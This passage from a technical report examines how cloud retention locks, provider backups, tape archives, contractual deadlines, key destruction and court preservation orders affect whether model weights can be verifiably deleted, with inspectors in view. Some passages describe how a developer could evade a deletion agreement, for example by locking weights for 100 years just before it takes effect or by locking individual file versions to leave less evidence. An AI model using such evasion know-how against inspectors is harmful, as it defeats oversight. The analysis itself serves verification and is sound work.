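|---|---|---|
| S3 Object Lock, governance mode | Until a date the owner chooses | Users with a special permission |
| S3 Object Lock, compliance mode | Until a date the owner chooses | Nobody, including the root user, except by closing the account |
| AWS Backup Vault Lock, governance mode | Forever, if the backup has no end date | Users with sufficient permissions |
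| AWS Backup Vault Lock, compliance mode | Forever, if the backup has no end date | Nobody, including AWS, while the account is open |
| Google Bucket Lock | 100 years | Nobody, except apparently by deleting the whole project |
| Azure immutable storage, locked policy | 400 years | Nobody, including administrators |

**S3 Object Lock** works only in buckets with versioning and protects individual versions. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* explains that overriding governance mode requires both a permission and an explicit instruction in the request. AWS's website adds that instruction automatically, so an administrator with the permission can delete a locked file there as if it weren't locked. Governance mode therefore does little to hinder a developer that wants to comply. In compliance mode, the owner can extend the retention period but never shorten it. A delete request that doesn't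 name a version succeeds on a locked file, but it only adds a delete marker. A request that names the locked version fails with an "access denied" error. A log can therefore show a successful delete request for a file that is still stored.

The owner can also place a legal hold, which has no end date. Any user with the relevant permission can remove it, but this does not end a retention period on the same file. In September, AWS's *Amazon S3 Object Lock now supports variable retention with event holds* (2026) announced a newer option that starts the retention period only when the owner releases an event hold. With a one-year period, a developer that released the hold on 1 March 2027 would have to keep the file until 1 March 2028. Shortening the period just before the release would not allow earlier deletion, because S3 never moves the end date earlier.

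**AWS Backup Vault Lock** applies to a vault, a container for backups. In compliance mode, the customer has a grace period of at least three days in which it can change or remove the lock. After that, AWS says, neither the customer nor AWS can change the lock or delete backups before their retention period ends, and a backup set to last "Always" will stay forever. However, if the customer closes its account and does not reopen it within 90 days, AWS deletes the vault's contents, even if they are locked. AWS is therefore technically able to delete locked data, but its own rule limits when it does so. Closing an account also affects everything else in it, so this way of deleting backups is practical only for a developer that kept its weights in a separate account.

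EBS has a similar lock for individual snapshots, and it can last up to 100 years. In compliance mode, the owner can set a period of up to 72 hours in which to reconsider. After that, according to AWS's *Amazon EBS snapshot lock concepts*, only closing the account removes the snapshot early. Alibaba Cloud describes a lock with the same maximum, as does Oracle's *Snapshot Locks*.

**Google's Bucket Lock** makes a bucket's retention policy permanent. The policy also covers files already in the bucket, and the retention period runs from each file's upload, so a developer that locks a ten-year policy today must keep weights uploaded a year ago for another nine years. Google's key service also prevents cryptographic erasure by blocking the destruction of any key that encrypts files still under a locked policy. A developer that supplied its own key from outside Google could presumably still destroy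 it.

Google places a "lien" on the surrounding project, the unit that groups a customer's resources, to block its deletion. The project's owner has permission to remove the lien, so deleting the whole project appears to be possible. After the lock on a file ends, soft delete can keep the file for up to 90 more days.

**Azure's immutable storage** starts with an unlocked policy, which an administrator can shorten or remove. Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about how well an unlocked policy prevents deletion, but this hardly matters if the administrator can remove the policy. Microsoft recommends locking the policy, typically within 24 hours, after which nobody can shorten it. Microsoft's *Container-level write once, read many (WORM) policies for immutable blob data* says that an attempt to delete the whole storage account also fails while a protected container still has a file in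 it. If the customer stops paying, the ordinary terms of its contract determine how long Microsoft keeps the data, so a locked file may disappear long before a 400-year retention period ends. Legal holds work much as they do in S3.

### Ransomware protection and the deletion of weights

Ransomware attackers make data unusable and demand payment to restore it. A victim with good backups can refuse to pay, so attackers try to destroy the backups first, often with an administrator's stolen password. Soft delete gives the victim some days to notice the deletion and recover the backups. A compliance lock is much stronger, because even an attacker with full control of the account cannot delete the data.

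The retention lock also stops the developer from deleting the copy. An administrator who has agreed to remove a model sends the same request, with the same credentials, as a thief who has stolen the administrator's password, so a lock that let the administrator delete the copy would also let the thief delete it.

Suppose a developer stores its weights in an S3 bucket that applies a one-year compliance lock to every new file. It uploads the final weights on 1 February 2027. In April its government joins an agreement that requires deletion by 30 June. The developer is willing, but it cannot delete the file until 1 February 2028, seven months after the deadline. It could close the account, but the file would be deleted only after a 90-day wait, so it would have had to close the account by 1 April to meet the deadline. It could also destroy the encryption key, if the provider allows that and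 the developer can convince the inspector that no other copy of the key exists.

Meanwhile, the model remains fully usable. Retention locks prevent people from changing or deleting data but not from reading it, and AWS lets customers share and copy locked EBS snapshots. Vault Lock does not prevent sharing of the EBS snapshots in a vault either, unless the customer blocks it separately. The developer would therefore have a legitimate reason to keep the weights for seven months and could make more copies during that time.

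An unwilling developer could deliberately create such a reason by putting a 100-year lock on its weights the week before an agreement took effect. It could then truthfully say that it was unable to delete them. The timing would reveal this if the inspector could establish when the lock began. Azure records the user, time and length of changes to a locked policy on a container, but not changes to policies on individual file versions, so a developer could leave less evidence by locking individual versions instead.

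Much of this conflict is avoidable, because owners can extend a lock but not shorten it. A developer could lock its weights for 30 days and renew the lock every week. The weights would then always be protected from an attacker for at least another 23 days, and the developer could delete them within 30 days of its last renewal. This would work well in S3, where a bucket's owner can also set a maximum retention period. That limit would stop an employee from extending the lock to 100 years, unless the employee could also change the bucket's policy. In Azure, the developer would have to lock individual file versions, because a locked policy on a container can be extended only five times.

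## Backups and tape archives

A customer's account shows old versions, snapshots and locks, but not the backups the provider makes to recover from its own disasters. Customers have no command to list, restore or delete these backups, so an inspector could search a developer's entire account without finding any sign of them.

### Why backups outlive a deletion

Replicas follow the live data, so a mistaken deletion soon reaches all of them. For this reason, Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter on how the company protects its users' data, rejects replication as a substitute for backups. Of the 19 data recoveries that Google's engineers reviewed, the hardest involved damage or deletion that nobody discovered until weeks or months after the faulty software went into use. A backup helps in such a case only if it is kept for months after the deletion. Blum, in *Solidifying The Cloud*, a talk about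 Google's backup system, adds that replicas run the same code on the same data and so share the same hidden faults.

Customers decide when to delete their own snapshots, but a provider's backup combines many customers' data into what *Deleting your data in Google Cloud Platform* (Chiang, 2018) calls "large aggregate chunks". Removing one customer's file before the whole backup expires would require rewriting the chunk that contains it.

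### Calculating when the last backup expires

Suppose the provider makes the last backup containing the file *b* days after the deletion request and keeps that backup for *R* days. The copy then lasts until *b* + *R* days after the request. If the provider made that backup before the request, *b* is negative.

Often *b* is positive, because a file can stay on the live systems for weeks after the request. Google Cloud allows an internal recovery period of up to 30 days for some deletions. Google's engineers also describe "lazy deletion", in which the provider keeps data for up to a few weeks after the customer's software has lost access to it. Backups made during this time may include the file.

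The figures in this example are illustrative, since Google Cloud does not give the retention period for each kind of backup. A provider backs up its live systems daily, weekly and every 30 days. It keeps the daily backups for 14 days, the weekly ones for 56 and the monthly ones for 120. The last weekly backup before the deletion request was on day −3 and the last monthly one on day −12. The table shows when the last copy of each kind expires if the file leaves the live systems on day 0, 30 or 60, just after any backup due that day.

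| Backup | File leaves on day 0 | File leaves on day 30 | File leaves on day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily, kept 14 days | 0 + 14 = day 14 | 30 + 14 = day 44 | 60 + 14 = day 74 |
| Weekly, kept 56 days | −3 + 56 = day 53 | 25 + 56 = day 81 | 60 + 56 = day 116 |
| Monthly, kept 120 days | −12 + 120 = day 108 | 18 + 120 = day 138 | 48 + 120 = day 168 |

The monthly copy lasts longest in every column. If a monthly backup fell on day 60, its copy would last until day 180, the limit of Google Cloud's published commitment.

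A backup includes only files that exist when the provider makes it. If the developer saved a checkpoint on day −10 and the checkpoint left the live systems on day 0, the monthly backup of day −12 would not include it, and its last copy would expire on day 53. Finished weights, which a developer may store for a year, are much more likely to be in the monthly backups.

Incremental backups can make residual copies last longer, because each one stores only changes and is useless without the earlier ones. Google's engineers warn against an extreme case, in which a company made a full backup three years ago and daily incremental ones ever since. A full restore would require more than 1,000 interdependent backups. A model deleted yesterday would still be in that chain, and the company could not discard the backups that hold it without making the later ones unusable.

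The provider retires the backup on day *b* + *R*, but the data remains until something overwrites it, which can take much longer on tape than on disk.

### Why one file cannot be cut out of a tape

Magnetic tape is a cheap way to store data that people rarely read. Lauhoff (2026) gives its cost as about $2 per terabyte, compared with $15 for hard disks, but the tape figure appears to assume that the data compresses well, and model weights do not. *Project Silica* (Anderson, Aranas and colleagues, 2023) describes a modern tape as over a kilometre long. Winding it can take more than a minute, after which the drive reads about 360 MB per second.

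Tape drives write data in sequence. In LTFS, a common file system for tape, new files always go at the end, and deleting a file marks its blocks as unavailable without freeing them (Horison, *LTFS for the Zettabyte Era*, 2022). *LTO 8* (Ishimoto, 2020) gives the same rule for one of IBM's tape programs, where the space becomes free only when someone reformats or wipes the whole tape. The operator can't overwrite just the deleted file either, because the drive treats the end of its latest writing as the end of the tape's contents and would cut off everything stored after that point.

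The LTO Program (2026), the group of companies behind the widely used LTO tape format, reports that a 40 TB cartridge came out early this year. The one-terabyte weight file would fill a fortieth of it. To wipe the cartridge without losing other data, the operator would first have to copy the other 39 TB, which takes about 30 hours at 360 MB per second.

Operators therefore wait to reclaim a tape until enough of its data has expired. IBM's backup software checks at least once an hour whether any tape has passed a set threshold of reclaimable space, and copies the remaining files from such tapes to others. IBM's *RECLAIM STGPOOL (Reclaim volumes in a sequential-access storage pool)* recommends a threshold of at least 50%, so that the files from two tapes fit on one. On a full 40 TB cartridge, about 20 TB of data would have to expire, and the weight file is only part of that. If the other files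 are records with a ten-year retention period, the weights could stay on the tape for ten years.

IBM's *How to use space more efficiently in a VTL* explains that reclaiming a tape leaves the old data in place until new data overwrites it. The same is true of ShardStore's disks. Write-once tapes cannot be reused, so their contents last until somebody destroys the cartridge.

The tape system at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, physically deletes nothing until it reclaims the tape, and it keeps the records of deleted files so that staff can restore them (Leduc, 2024, *Restoring deleted tape files in EOSCTA*). When the system moves a file to a new tape, staff can also restore the old copy until they reclaim the old tape, according to CERN's *Repacking questions*.

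Reclaiming tapes can take a long time. CERN (2025) expected its next large campaign to take a year and a half to move around 400 PB off older tapes. *Challenges of repack in the era of the high-capacity tape cartridge* (Afonso, 2024) reports that one modern tape can contain millions of files, and that copying such tapes made CERN's system unresponsive, even to ordinary users. An operator with similar problems would have a good reason to put off reclaiming tapes. CERN rarely deletes anything, so its timings are a poor guide to a commercial cloud, but a cloud provider's tapes have the same physical limits.

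The tape is unlikely to wear out first. Anderson and colleagues put tape's lifetime at about ten years, and *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a cost model for storing AI-generated content, assumes 30 years.

### Offsite storage and disposal

Some tapes leave the data centre. Google trucked the backup tapes for its music service to offsite storage because it had more room. A cartridge on a shelf draws no power, so an inspector could not detect it from electricity records. In Google's system, as Blum describes it, any available site could make a backup, and staff could move the tapes afterwards. To find the tapes, an inspector would need the provider's tape catalogue and, if a contractor stores them, the contractor's records.

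Google also wrote redundant data across several tapes so that it could rebuild the contents of a broken one. Destroying the only cartridge that contains a weight file might therefore not eliminate the file, since the provider could reconstruct it from the other tapes in the set.

An operator can erase a tape completely by overwriting it from end to end, which takes about 31 hours for 40 TB at the speed given above. Writing a new label at the beginning is much quicker but leaves nearly all the old data in place. A degausser, which applies a strong magnetic field, erases a cartridge in seconds and works even if no drive can read the tape. It also removes the factory-written tracks that guide an LTO drive, so nobody can use the cartridge again. Operators can also shred or burn tapes.

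Before destroying a tape cartridge, the provider has to move other customers' data off it, as with a shared drive. Destroying the encryption key instead avoids this step and works even for tapes in a distant warehouse, if nobody has kept a copy of the key. Google Cloud's published procedure for retiring storage media covers hard drives and does not mention tapes.

### Archive storage that customers buy

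Providers also sell archive storage, which is cheap, slow, and meant for files that customers rarely need. People easily confuse it with the provider's backups, especially since both may be on tape. A file in archive storage belongs to the customer, appears in the customer's account, and stays there until the customer or a lifecycle rule deletes it, regardless of the provider's backup schedule.

AWS retrieves files from its S3 Glacier Deep Archive storage class within 12 hours. At its launch in 2019, the class cost about $1 per terabyte per month, according to Tech Monitor, so a developer could have kept the weight file there for about $12 a year. AWS also offers "virtual tapes", which imitate cartridges so that customers can keep using their existing backup software. AWS stores archived virtual tapes in the Glacier storage classes, according to its *How Tape Gateway works*, so an inspector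 who finds hundreds of tapes listed in an account should not expect to find a physical cartridge for each one.

When a customer deletes an archived file, it disappears from the account. But if the provider stored the file on tape, the data stays there until the provider reclaims and reuses the tape.

### What the large providers say about tape

Microsoft has been fairly open about its use of tape. *Microsoft Prefers Tape for Azure Archival Storage Tier* (Maleval, 2018) reported that the company considered Blu-ray discs and hard disks for Azure's archive class before choosing tape. It was building libraries with up to 72 drives and 12,000 cartridges. With 40 TB cartridges, one such library could hold 480,000 copies of the weight file. *Design and Operation of Exascale Archives in Azure* (Ogus and Joshi, 2024) still listed tape alongside flash and hard disks, in an archive of exabytes (millions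 of terabytes) spread over hundreds of data centres. *Microsoft's Project Silica* (DSHR's Blog, July 2026) also referred to Azure's archive layer as tape-based.

Ogus and Joshi also describe other places where a copy might be. Azure collects incoming data in a staging area before writing it in sequence, and puts a file back into online storage when the customer asks to read it. None of these accounts covers how long Azure takes to reclaim a tape after a deletion, or whether Microsoft uses tape for its own backups.

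AWS has disclosed much less. When Tech Monitor asked in 2019 whether Glacier Deep Archive used tape, the company replied, "We don't specify the type of storage media used." Google has confirmed that it backed up Gmail and Google Music to tape, but those cases are more than ten years old. Google Cloud's description of its deletion process does not mention tape.

Anderson and colleagues, who all worked at Microsoft, write that large cloud providers usually combine hard disks and tape. They were well placed to know, but their statement does not establish what AWS or Google uses for a particular service. Tape is still widely used. The LTO Program reports that 160.3 exabytes shipped in 2025, slightly below the 2024 record of 176.5. It also reports that shipments in the first quarter of 2026 were 57% higher than a year earlier.

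Stefanovici (2024) notes in *Project Silica* that backup was tape's original market but is only a small fraction of archive use today. Model weights may therefore be on a cloud provider's tape because the developer bought archive storage, in which case the developer can at least see and delete the file.

Microsoft has also developed a possible replacement for tape, in which a laser writes data permanently into glass. Glass plates can't be overwritten, so Anderson and colleagues handle deletion by destroying the file's encryption key and removing the records that point to the file. Once a plate holds no live data, the operator can melt it down. If the plate isn't melted, the encrypted file could last for more than 1,000 years, and its deletion would depend entirely on the key having been destroyed. DSHR's Blog reports that the research phase is complete but predicts that the technology will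 fail commercially, because the lasers are expensive and tape is well established.

### Gmail in 2011

Google has twice described restoring lost data from tape. On 27 February 2011, 0.02% of Gmail users found their accounts empty. In Google's announcement, *Gmail back soon for everyone*, Treynor (2011) blamed a fault in a storage software update that had affected several copies of the data at once. The fault could not affect the tapes because they were offline.

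Accounts of the recovery time differ. Blum says that Google restored the data in less than two days, and Google's engineers write that they restored all the accounts within several hours of their initial estimate. IEEE Spectrum (2011) reported that Google first promised a fix by Monday night, but by Wednesday would no longer confirm that everyone would have their mail back that evening. In the last update, late on Wednesday, Treynor wrote that Gmail should be back to normal for the "vast majority" of affected users. Some of the difference probably comes from what each source measured, since Google still had to process the data from the tapes and move it into mailboxes.

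Google did not say how many tapes it used. Blum mentions an outside estimate of 200,000, which he calls unsubstantiated, and calculates that reading that many in two days would have taken about 8,000 drives. High Scalability's *How Google Backs Up the Internet Along With Exabytes of Other Data*, a summary of a talk by a Google engineer, adds that Google retrieved data from many parts of its systems, not only from tape. The Gmail case therefore shows that tape copies survived a deletion, but it does not show how much data Google could have recovered from tape alone.

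### Google Music in 2012

The loss at Google Music is more relevant to deleted models because the process Google had built to carry out users' deletion requests removed the files. Google first ran a redesigned version of this process on 6 February 2012. A timing fault caused it to wrongly delete about 600,000 tracks from the collections of 21,000 users. Google learned of the problem on 6 March, when a user reported that some tracks would not play.

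Google's engineers found 436,223 of the tracks, about 73%, on backup tapes. The first run alone had removed hundreds of thousands of tracks, so many of those found on tape had probably been gone from the live service for a month. The tapes were encrypted, but Google evidently still had the keys.

To restore the tracks, Google's engineers had to match each track to a backup and each backup to its tapes, using a tool they had tested in an emergency exercise a few weeks earlier. They split the job into 5,475 separate restores and recalled 5,337 tapes from offsite storage. Technicians removed thousands of other tapes from the libraries to make room and loaded the recalled ones by hand, which in earlier exercises had been hundreds of times faster than using the robots. A contractor left 1,862 tapes out of the first delivery. Seventeen tapes were bad, so Google had to send for the tapes with the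 redundant data. Users got the 436,223 tracks back on 13 March. By Google's count, the whole effort took just under seven days, including five for the recovery itself.

The recovery involved 1.5 PB of data, or about 3.4 GB for each track, which is hundreds of times the size of an ordinary song file. Most of the data was probably other material from the same large backups, although Google describes all of it as audio data.

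The remaining tracks, roughly 161,000, were not on tape because the faulty process had deleted them before Google backed them up, but many could still be recovered from other copies. Most were store-bought or promotional tracks, which Google replaced from the store's copies. For the rest, Google had the music software on users' devices upload the files again.

A terabyte of model weights would probably be easier to recover than the hundreds of thousands of songs in the Google Music recovery. It could fit on one modern cartridge, and a drive could read it in about 46 minutes, though finding the tape and bringing it back might take days. The main gap in the Google Music recovery was files that Google had not yet backed up, and a finished model that has been in storage for months has probably been backed up. The provider has the tapes and the catalogue, so a developer or government that wanted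 the model back would need the provider's help.

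## Deletion deadlines published by cloud providers

A provider's promises to its customers partly determine how long it may keep tapes and other copies of a deleted file. Several providers set a limit of 180 days in their documents, but they do not all count from the same event, and some providers give no final date.

Contracts are the best evidence where they exist. Google's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* forms part of its agreement with each cloud customer, and Microsoft (2025) makes its promises in a similar addendum dated 1 April 2025. AWS's terms are split between the customer agreement that AWS (2026) updated on 1 June, a data processing clause that Law Insider's *Common use of Return or Deletion of Customer Data Clause in Contracts* reproduces without a date, and AWS's instructions for closing an account. Oracle's terms are in its Cloud Hosting and Delivery Policies.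 CoreWeave specializes in renting out computing power for AI, and its *Terms of Service* (2022) bind every customer that opens an account.

The table also includes Google Cloud's description of its deletion process and Microsoft's published retention policy for Microsoft 365, its office software. These documents describe how the providers work and are not contracts.

| Provider and event | What starts the clock | Stages | Outer limit | Exceptions | Status |
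|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: customer deletes a file | Customer can no longer recover the file | Deletion "as soon as reasonably practicable" | 180 days | Law requires storage | Contract |
| Google: contract ends | End of the contract | Recovery period of up to 30 days, then up to 180 days for deletion | 210 days | Law requires storage; another contract covers the same data | Contract |
| Google Cloud: deletion process | Deletion request | Marking within 24 hours; recovery period of up to 30 days; active systems in about two months; backups within six months | About 180 days | None given | Description |
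| Microsoft: subscription ends | End of the subscription | 90 days of retention, then up to 90 for deletion | 180 days | Free trials, LinkedIn, and retention that the addendum authorises | Contract |
| Microsoft: customer deletes a file during a subscription | No clock | Customer can delete at any time | None given | None given | Contract |
| Microsoft 365: user or administrator deletes content | The deletion | None given | 30 days | None given | Description |
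| AWS: customer closes its account | Closure | 90 days in which the customer can reopen it, then deletion | None given | Activity-log settings | Description |
| AWS: customer deletes a file | No clock | Deletion on request | None given | None given | Contract |
| Oracle: service ends | End of the service | 60 days for retrieval, then deletion | None given | Law requires storage | Published policy |
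| CoreWeave: customer deletes a file | Customer can no longer recover the file | Deletion "as soon as reasonably practicable" | 180 days | None given | Contract |
| CoreWeave: contract ends or account closes | The end or closure, if the customer asks for deletion | Recovery period of up to 30 days, then up to 180 days for deletion | 210 days | None given | Contract |

### When the 180 days begin

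Google's 180-day contractual deadline starts once the customer has deleted the data and can no longer recover it. Under Google's default soft delete setting, a customer can restore a file for seven days after deleting it. If a developer deletes its weights on 1 March 2027, the 180 days therefore begin on 8 March and end on 4 September. With the longest soft delete period, 90 days, they would end on 26 November, 270 days after the delete command.

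If the developer has versioning on and deletes only the current version, the deletion deadline does not start running, because the developer can still restore the old one. Google could keep the file for years without breaking its promise. Before relying on the deadline, an inspector must establish that no recoverable version remains in the account and on which day the last one was removed.

According to Google Cloud's description of the process, deletion takes about six months from the request, including any recovery period set by an individual product. For a file with a 90-day soft delete period, the description and the contract could therefore give different final dates. The contract is safer to plan around because its date is later and Google is bound by it.

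CoreWeave uses almost the same words as Google for files that a customer deletes, including the condition that the customer can no longer recover them. When a contract ends, however, Google's terms already include the customer's instruction to delete everything that remains, while CoreWeave's customers "may" give such an instruction, and the deadline applies only if they do. A developer that let its CoreWeave contract lapse without asking for deletion could not point to any date by which its weights would be gone.

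Under Google's contract, if one agreement ends but a second still covers the same data, the instruction to delete takes effect only when the second agreement ends. A large developer may well have several agreements with Google, so the end of one is weak evidence that the deletion period has begun.

Microsoft's clearest deadline covers data that a customer leaves behind when a subscription ends. In its addendum, Microsoft promises that customers can delete data at any time during a subscription, but it sets no limit on how long it may take to remove the remaining copies. In its Azure documentation, it promises "complete deletion" on the customer's request, again without giving a deadline. The 30-day limit in the table covers only Microsoft 365, where few developers would keep a terabyte of weights.

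AWS sets no deadline for removing a single deleted file either. In the clause that Law Insider reproduces, AWS undertakes only to delete data when the customer requests it through the service's controls. AWS may well remove most data sooner than Google's limit requires, but an inspector can't name a day after which a remaining copy would be a breach.

### Google's stages, and the longest its backups can last

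The four periods that Google Cloud gives are easy to misread as a sum. Most of them overlap, because they start from the same request:

- **By the end of day 1:** Google aims to have marked the data for deletion.
- **Up to about day 30:** for some services and requests, an internal recovery period applies, in which Google can still undo a mistaken deletion.
- **By about day 60:** Google has generally finished removing the data from its active systems.
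- **By about day 180:** the last backups that contain the data have expired.

The recovery period applies, for example, when a customer deletes a whole project. Google first signals every product that holds part of the project, and those products suspend it. When the recovery period ends, Google sends another signal to start logical deletion, waits for each product to acknowledge it, and repeats the signal if necessary. These acknowledgements would interest an inspector because they come from the systems that hold the data rather than from the developer.

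Closing a Google account is a less reliable way to delete data. It deletes only projects that the account holder owns alone and that do not belong to an organisation. If two engineers own the project that contains the weights and one of them closes their account, the project stays.

The formula for backup expiry, day *b* + *R*, gives an upper limit on how long Google can keep a backup. As before, *b* is the day of the last backup that includes the file and *R* is the retention period. If "about two months" means 60 days, and Google goes on backing up the file until it leaves the active systems, then *b* can be as late as 60. To meet a limit of 180 days, Google needs

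60 + *R* ≤ 180, so *R* ≤ 120 days.

No backup of this kind could then last longer than about four months. The result depends on several assumptions, and changing them moves it a good deal:

| Assumption | Latest *b* | Longest possible *R* |
|---|---|---|
| The file leaves the active systems on the day of the request | 0 | 180 days |
| It leaves on day 60, with any recovery period included | 60 | 120 days |
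| It leaves 60 days after a 30-day recovery period | 90 | 90 days |
| As in the row above, and the limit also covers 30 days for overwriting the expired backup | 90 | 60 days |

The 120-day row best fits Google Cloud's wording, in which the two months start at the request. The last row matters because Google Cloud's description does not specify whether the 180 days include the time before new data overwrites an expired backup.

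The calculation is mainly useful to an inspector for deciding what to ask Google. If Google disclosed the retention period of its longest-lived backup and the day the file left the active systems, the inspector could work out an expiry date for that file, which might be months earlier than day 180.

In its addendum, Microsoft commits to keeping recovery copies, updating them at least once a week if anything has changed, and storing them away from the main equipment. A finished model that has been in a covered service for more than a week is therefore probably in at least one such copy. This gives the backup interval *b*, but without a retention period it does not give *R*.

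### Leaving the provider altogether

A developer could also end its contract or close its account, which affects everything stored there. At AWS, closing an account starts a 90-day period in which the customer can reopen it. To do so, the customer must contact support and must pay any outstanding balance within 30 days of the closure. The customer cannot access its files unless it reopens the account. After 90 days the closure becomes permanent and AWS deletes the contents, but it gives no deadline for finishing the deletion.

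When a customer closes an AWS account, AWS does not delete the account's "trails", the settings that make its CloudTrail service record activity in the account. Trails can keep delivering records after the closure unless the customer removed them beforehand. This is useful to an inspector, who would want the record of what happened to the weights to remain after the weights are deleted.

Large developers often group many AWS accounts into one organisation, and AWS limits how quickly they can close them. In any 30-day period, an organisation can close a tenth of its member accounts, or ten if that is more, up to 1,000. A developer with 50 member accounts could close ten on day 0 and ten more every 30 days. It would close the last group on day 120, and that group's 90-day period would end on day 210. The limit doesn't delay a developer that can delete its files directly. It matters most for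 files under a compliance lock, which AWS deletes early only if the customer closes the account.

AWS's contract also sets periods that are easy to confuse with a deletion deadline. AWS promises that for 30 days after most terminations it will not remove a customer's content because of the termination. This minimum storage period protects customers who have not yet moved their data. The data processing clause gives customers 90 days after termination to retrieve or delete any remaining content, and requires them to close their accounts by the end of that time. If a customer waited the full 90 days to close its account, and the 90-day period for reopening it followed, AWS would begin the final deletion about 180 days after termination.

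Microsoft also keeps the data for 90 days after a subscription ends, in an account with limited functions from which the customer can extract it. Microsoft then has another 90 days to delete the data, which it specifies includes cached and backup copies. If a developer's subscription ended on 1 March 2027, Microsoft would have until 28 August to finish deleting the data. But the developer could still download the weights during the first 90 days, so an inspector would want the developer to delete them before the subscription ended.

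A subscriber can also ask for expedited removal, in which case Microsoft deletes all user data three days after an administrator enters a code that Microsoft supplies. Microsoft's examples are from its office software and include data under a hold in email and document storage. It is doubtful that Microsoft could remove a large model from every Azure backup in three days.

Under the May version of its policies (Oracle, 2026), Oracle makes data available for retrieval for 60 days after a service ends, or 30 days after a free trial, and then deletes it. It has no duty to keep the data after that period and sets no deadline for finishing the deletion. Customers with Oracle equipment in their own buildings must let Oracle collect it when the service ends, so an inspector would have to examine the drives before Oracle took them away.

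### What the contracts are worth to an inspector

A contractual deadline is better evidence than a description, because a provider that misses the deadline has broken an agreement. Google Cloud's description, by contrast, carries a notice that it describes the situation in May 2024 and that Google's policies may change. However, only the provider and the developer are parties to the contract. If Google kept a copy of the weights for a year, the developer could complain, but a developer that secretly wanted the model to survive would have no reason to. The inspector would have no rights under the contract unless an agreement or a law granted them.

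Providers also change their terms. Google lists 14 earlier versions of its terms for Google Cloud Platform, from October 2016 to April 2024. Microsoft generally applies the addendum that is current when a customer buys or renews a subscription until that subscription ends. AWS can change its agreement at any time by posting a new version. An inspector would therefore need the text that applied to the developer on the day of deletion, which may not be the version on the provider's website.

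Large customers may have negotiated different terms. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, has its own deletion clause. The filing blacks out the length of the recovery period and the words after "as soon as reasonably practicable", where the standard terms set a 180-day limit. The clause also omits the standard deadline for files deleted during the contract. An inspector might ask about Meta's model weights, but the public cannot see what deletion deadline applies to them. The figures in the table are therefore a reasonable guide for ordinary customers but a poor one for frontier developers.

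### Destroying the key before the backups expire

Cryptographic erasure can make a file unreadable long before these deadlines. Cloud services commonly encrypt a file with a data key, then encrypt the data key with a master key that stays in a separate key service. To read the file, the storage service needs the key service to decrypt the data key. Destroying the master key leaves no way to decrypt the data key, so every replica and backup that depends on it becomes unreadable.

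According to Google Cloud, destroying the key makes the data unreadable whether Google or the customer supplied the key. In the earlier backup-schedule example, the last monthly copy of a file expired on day 168. If the developer had destroyed the only key on day 30, the file would have been unreadable for the remaining 138 days.

A developer can start this process itself only if it encrypted the weights under a key it controls. Many customers leave encryption to the provider, and on AWS they cannot delete the keys that AWS manages for them. Switching to a new key just before the deletion does not help, because older backups still depend on the old one. The developer also has to check what else the key protects. If it used one master key for all its storage, destroying that key would destroy all its other data too, so even an honest developer has a reason to hesitate.

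Providers delay the destruction of keys for the same reason that they offer soft delete: a mistake would be irreversible. As of 2025, the main key services worked as follows:

- **AWS** made customers wait between 7 and 30 days, with 30 as the default.
- **Google Cloud** also had a default of 30 days. Customers could choose a period between 24 hours and 120 days, but only when they created the key.
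- **Azure** kept a deleted key recoverable for 7 to 90 days, with 90 as the default. An administrator with the right permission could remove it sooner, unless the customer had turned on "purge protection".

During the wait, the key cannot be used, but the customer can restore it by cancelling the deletion. The weights are therefore in much the same state as a soft-deleted file. On Azure's default setting, they could remain recoverable for 90 days after the developer announces the key's deletion, so an inspector should count from the end of the wait.

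A model that is already running can keep running after the cloud provider blocks use of the master key. When a customer attaches an encrypted disk to a server on AWS, the server's host machine receives the unlocked data key and keeps it in memory. The disk keeps working until somebody detaches it, even if the master key is awaiting destruction. An inspector would have to see the servers shut down, or at least the disks detached, before treating the key's deletion as effective.

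AWS also lets customers import a key that they created elsewhere and delete it from AWS immediately, without the wait. However, the customer could have kept a copy of the key, and importing it again would make the data recoverable. This method is therefore the least convincing to an inspector who distrusts the developer, even though it is the fastest.

If the provider generated the key and never released it, the inspector has to trust the provider. The key service must protect its keys from loss, so it presumably keeps backups of them, and the file is unrecoverable only once those backups are gone too.

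### When the law requires a provider to keep data

Google, Oracle and Microsoft all make exceptions for data that the law requires them to keep. CoreWeave's *Data Processing Addendum* (2024) is more specific, letting the company retain data under a court order or subpoena, or to preserve evidence when it expects a lawsuit. The addendum applies to personal data, which may not include model weights, but CoreWeave's general terms also let it preserve any information it reasonably believes necessary to respond to legal process.

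The best-known recent example of such an order concerned chat logs. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in federal court in Manhattan in December 2023. The newspaper and other publishers wanted to examine ChatGPT's output to users and worried that deleted chats might contain evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and set apart all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, until the court ruled further. The order applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

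OpenAI normally removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. OpenAI said the order covered users of the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and companies that used its API without a special agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, or business customers whose agreements barred OpenAI from keeping logs. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it on 26 June.

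The general duty lasted 136 days. On 9 October 2025, Wang approved an agreement between the parties that ended it as of 26 September. OpenAI could then resume its usual deletion of new logs, except for accounts that the publishers had singled out. It still had to keep the logs it had already preserved. A chat that a user deleted in June 2025, expecting it to be gone by July, might therefore still have existed after the order ended.

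A similar order could cover model weights, although this one did not. In a copyright case, the weights may be evidence of whether a model has memorised protected text, so a court might order the developer to keep weights that an international agreement required it to delete. The developer would then have a genuine legal reason for missing the deadline. It could hand the weights to the court or store them under supervision, but either would leave a complete copy.

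Slow deletion gives courts more time to interrupt it. OpenAI's users had deleted some of the affected chats before 13 May, but the order still applied to them because OpenAI had not yet removed them. Suppose a developer deletes a file of model weights on 1 March, and on 1 June a court orders the provider to preserve it. Under a 180-day limit, the provider may still have a backup, which it would have to keep past its normal expiry. If the developer had destroyed the encryption key in April, the provider could preserve only encrypted data.

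The developer might not know that the provider had kept a copy. AWS promises to notify customers of a legal order to access or disclose their content, unless doing so would violate the law or the order. If a secret order led the provider to keep a copy, the developer could truthfully tell an inspector that it knew of none. The inspector could ask the provider directly, but the provider might be forbidden to answer.

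## Cases in which deleted data survived

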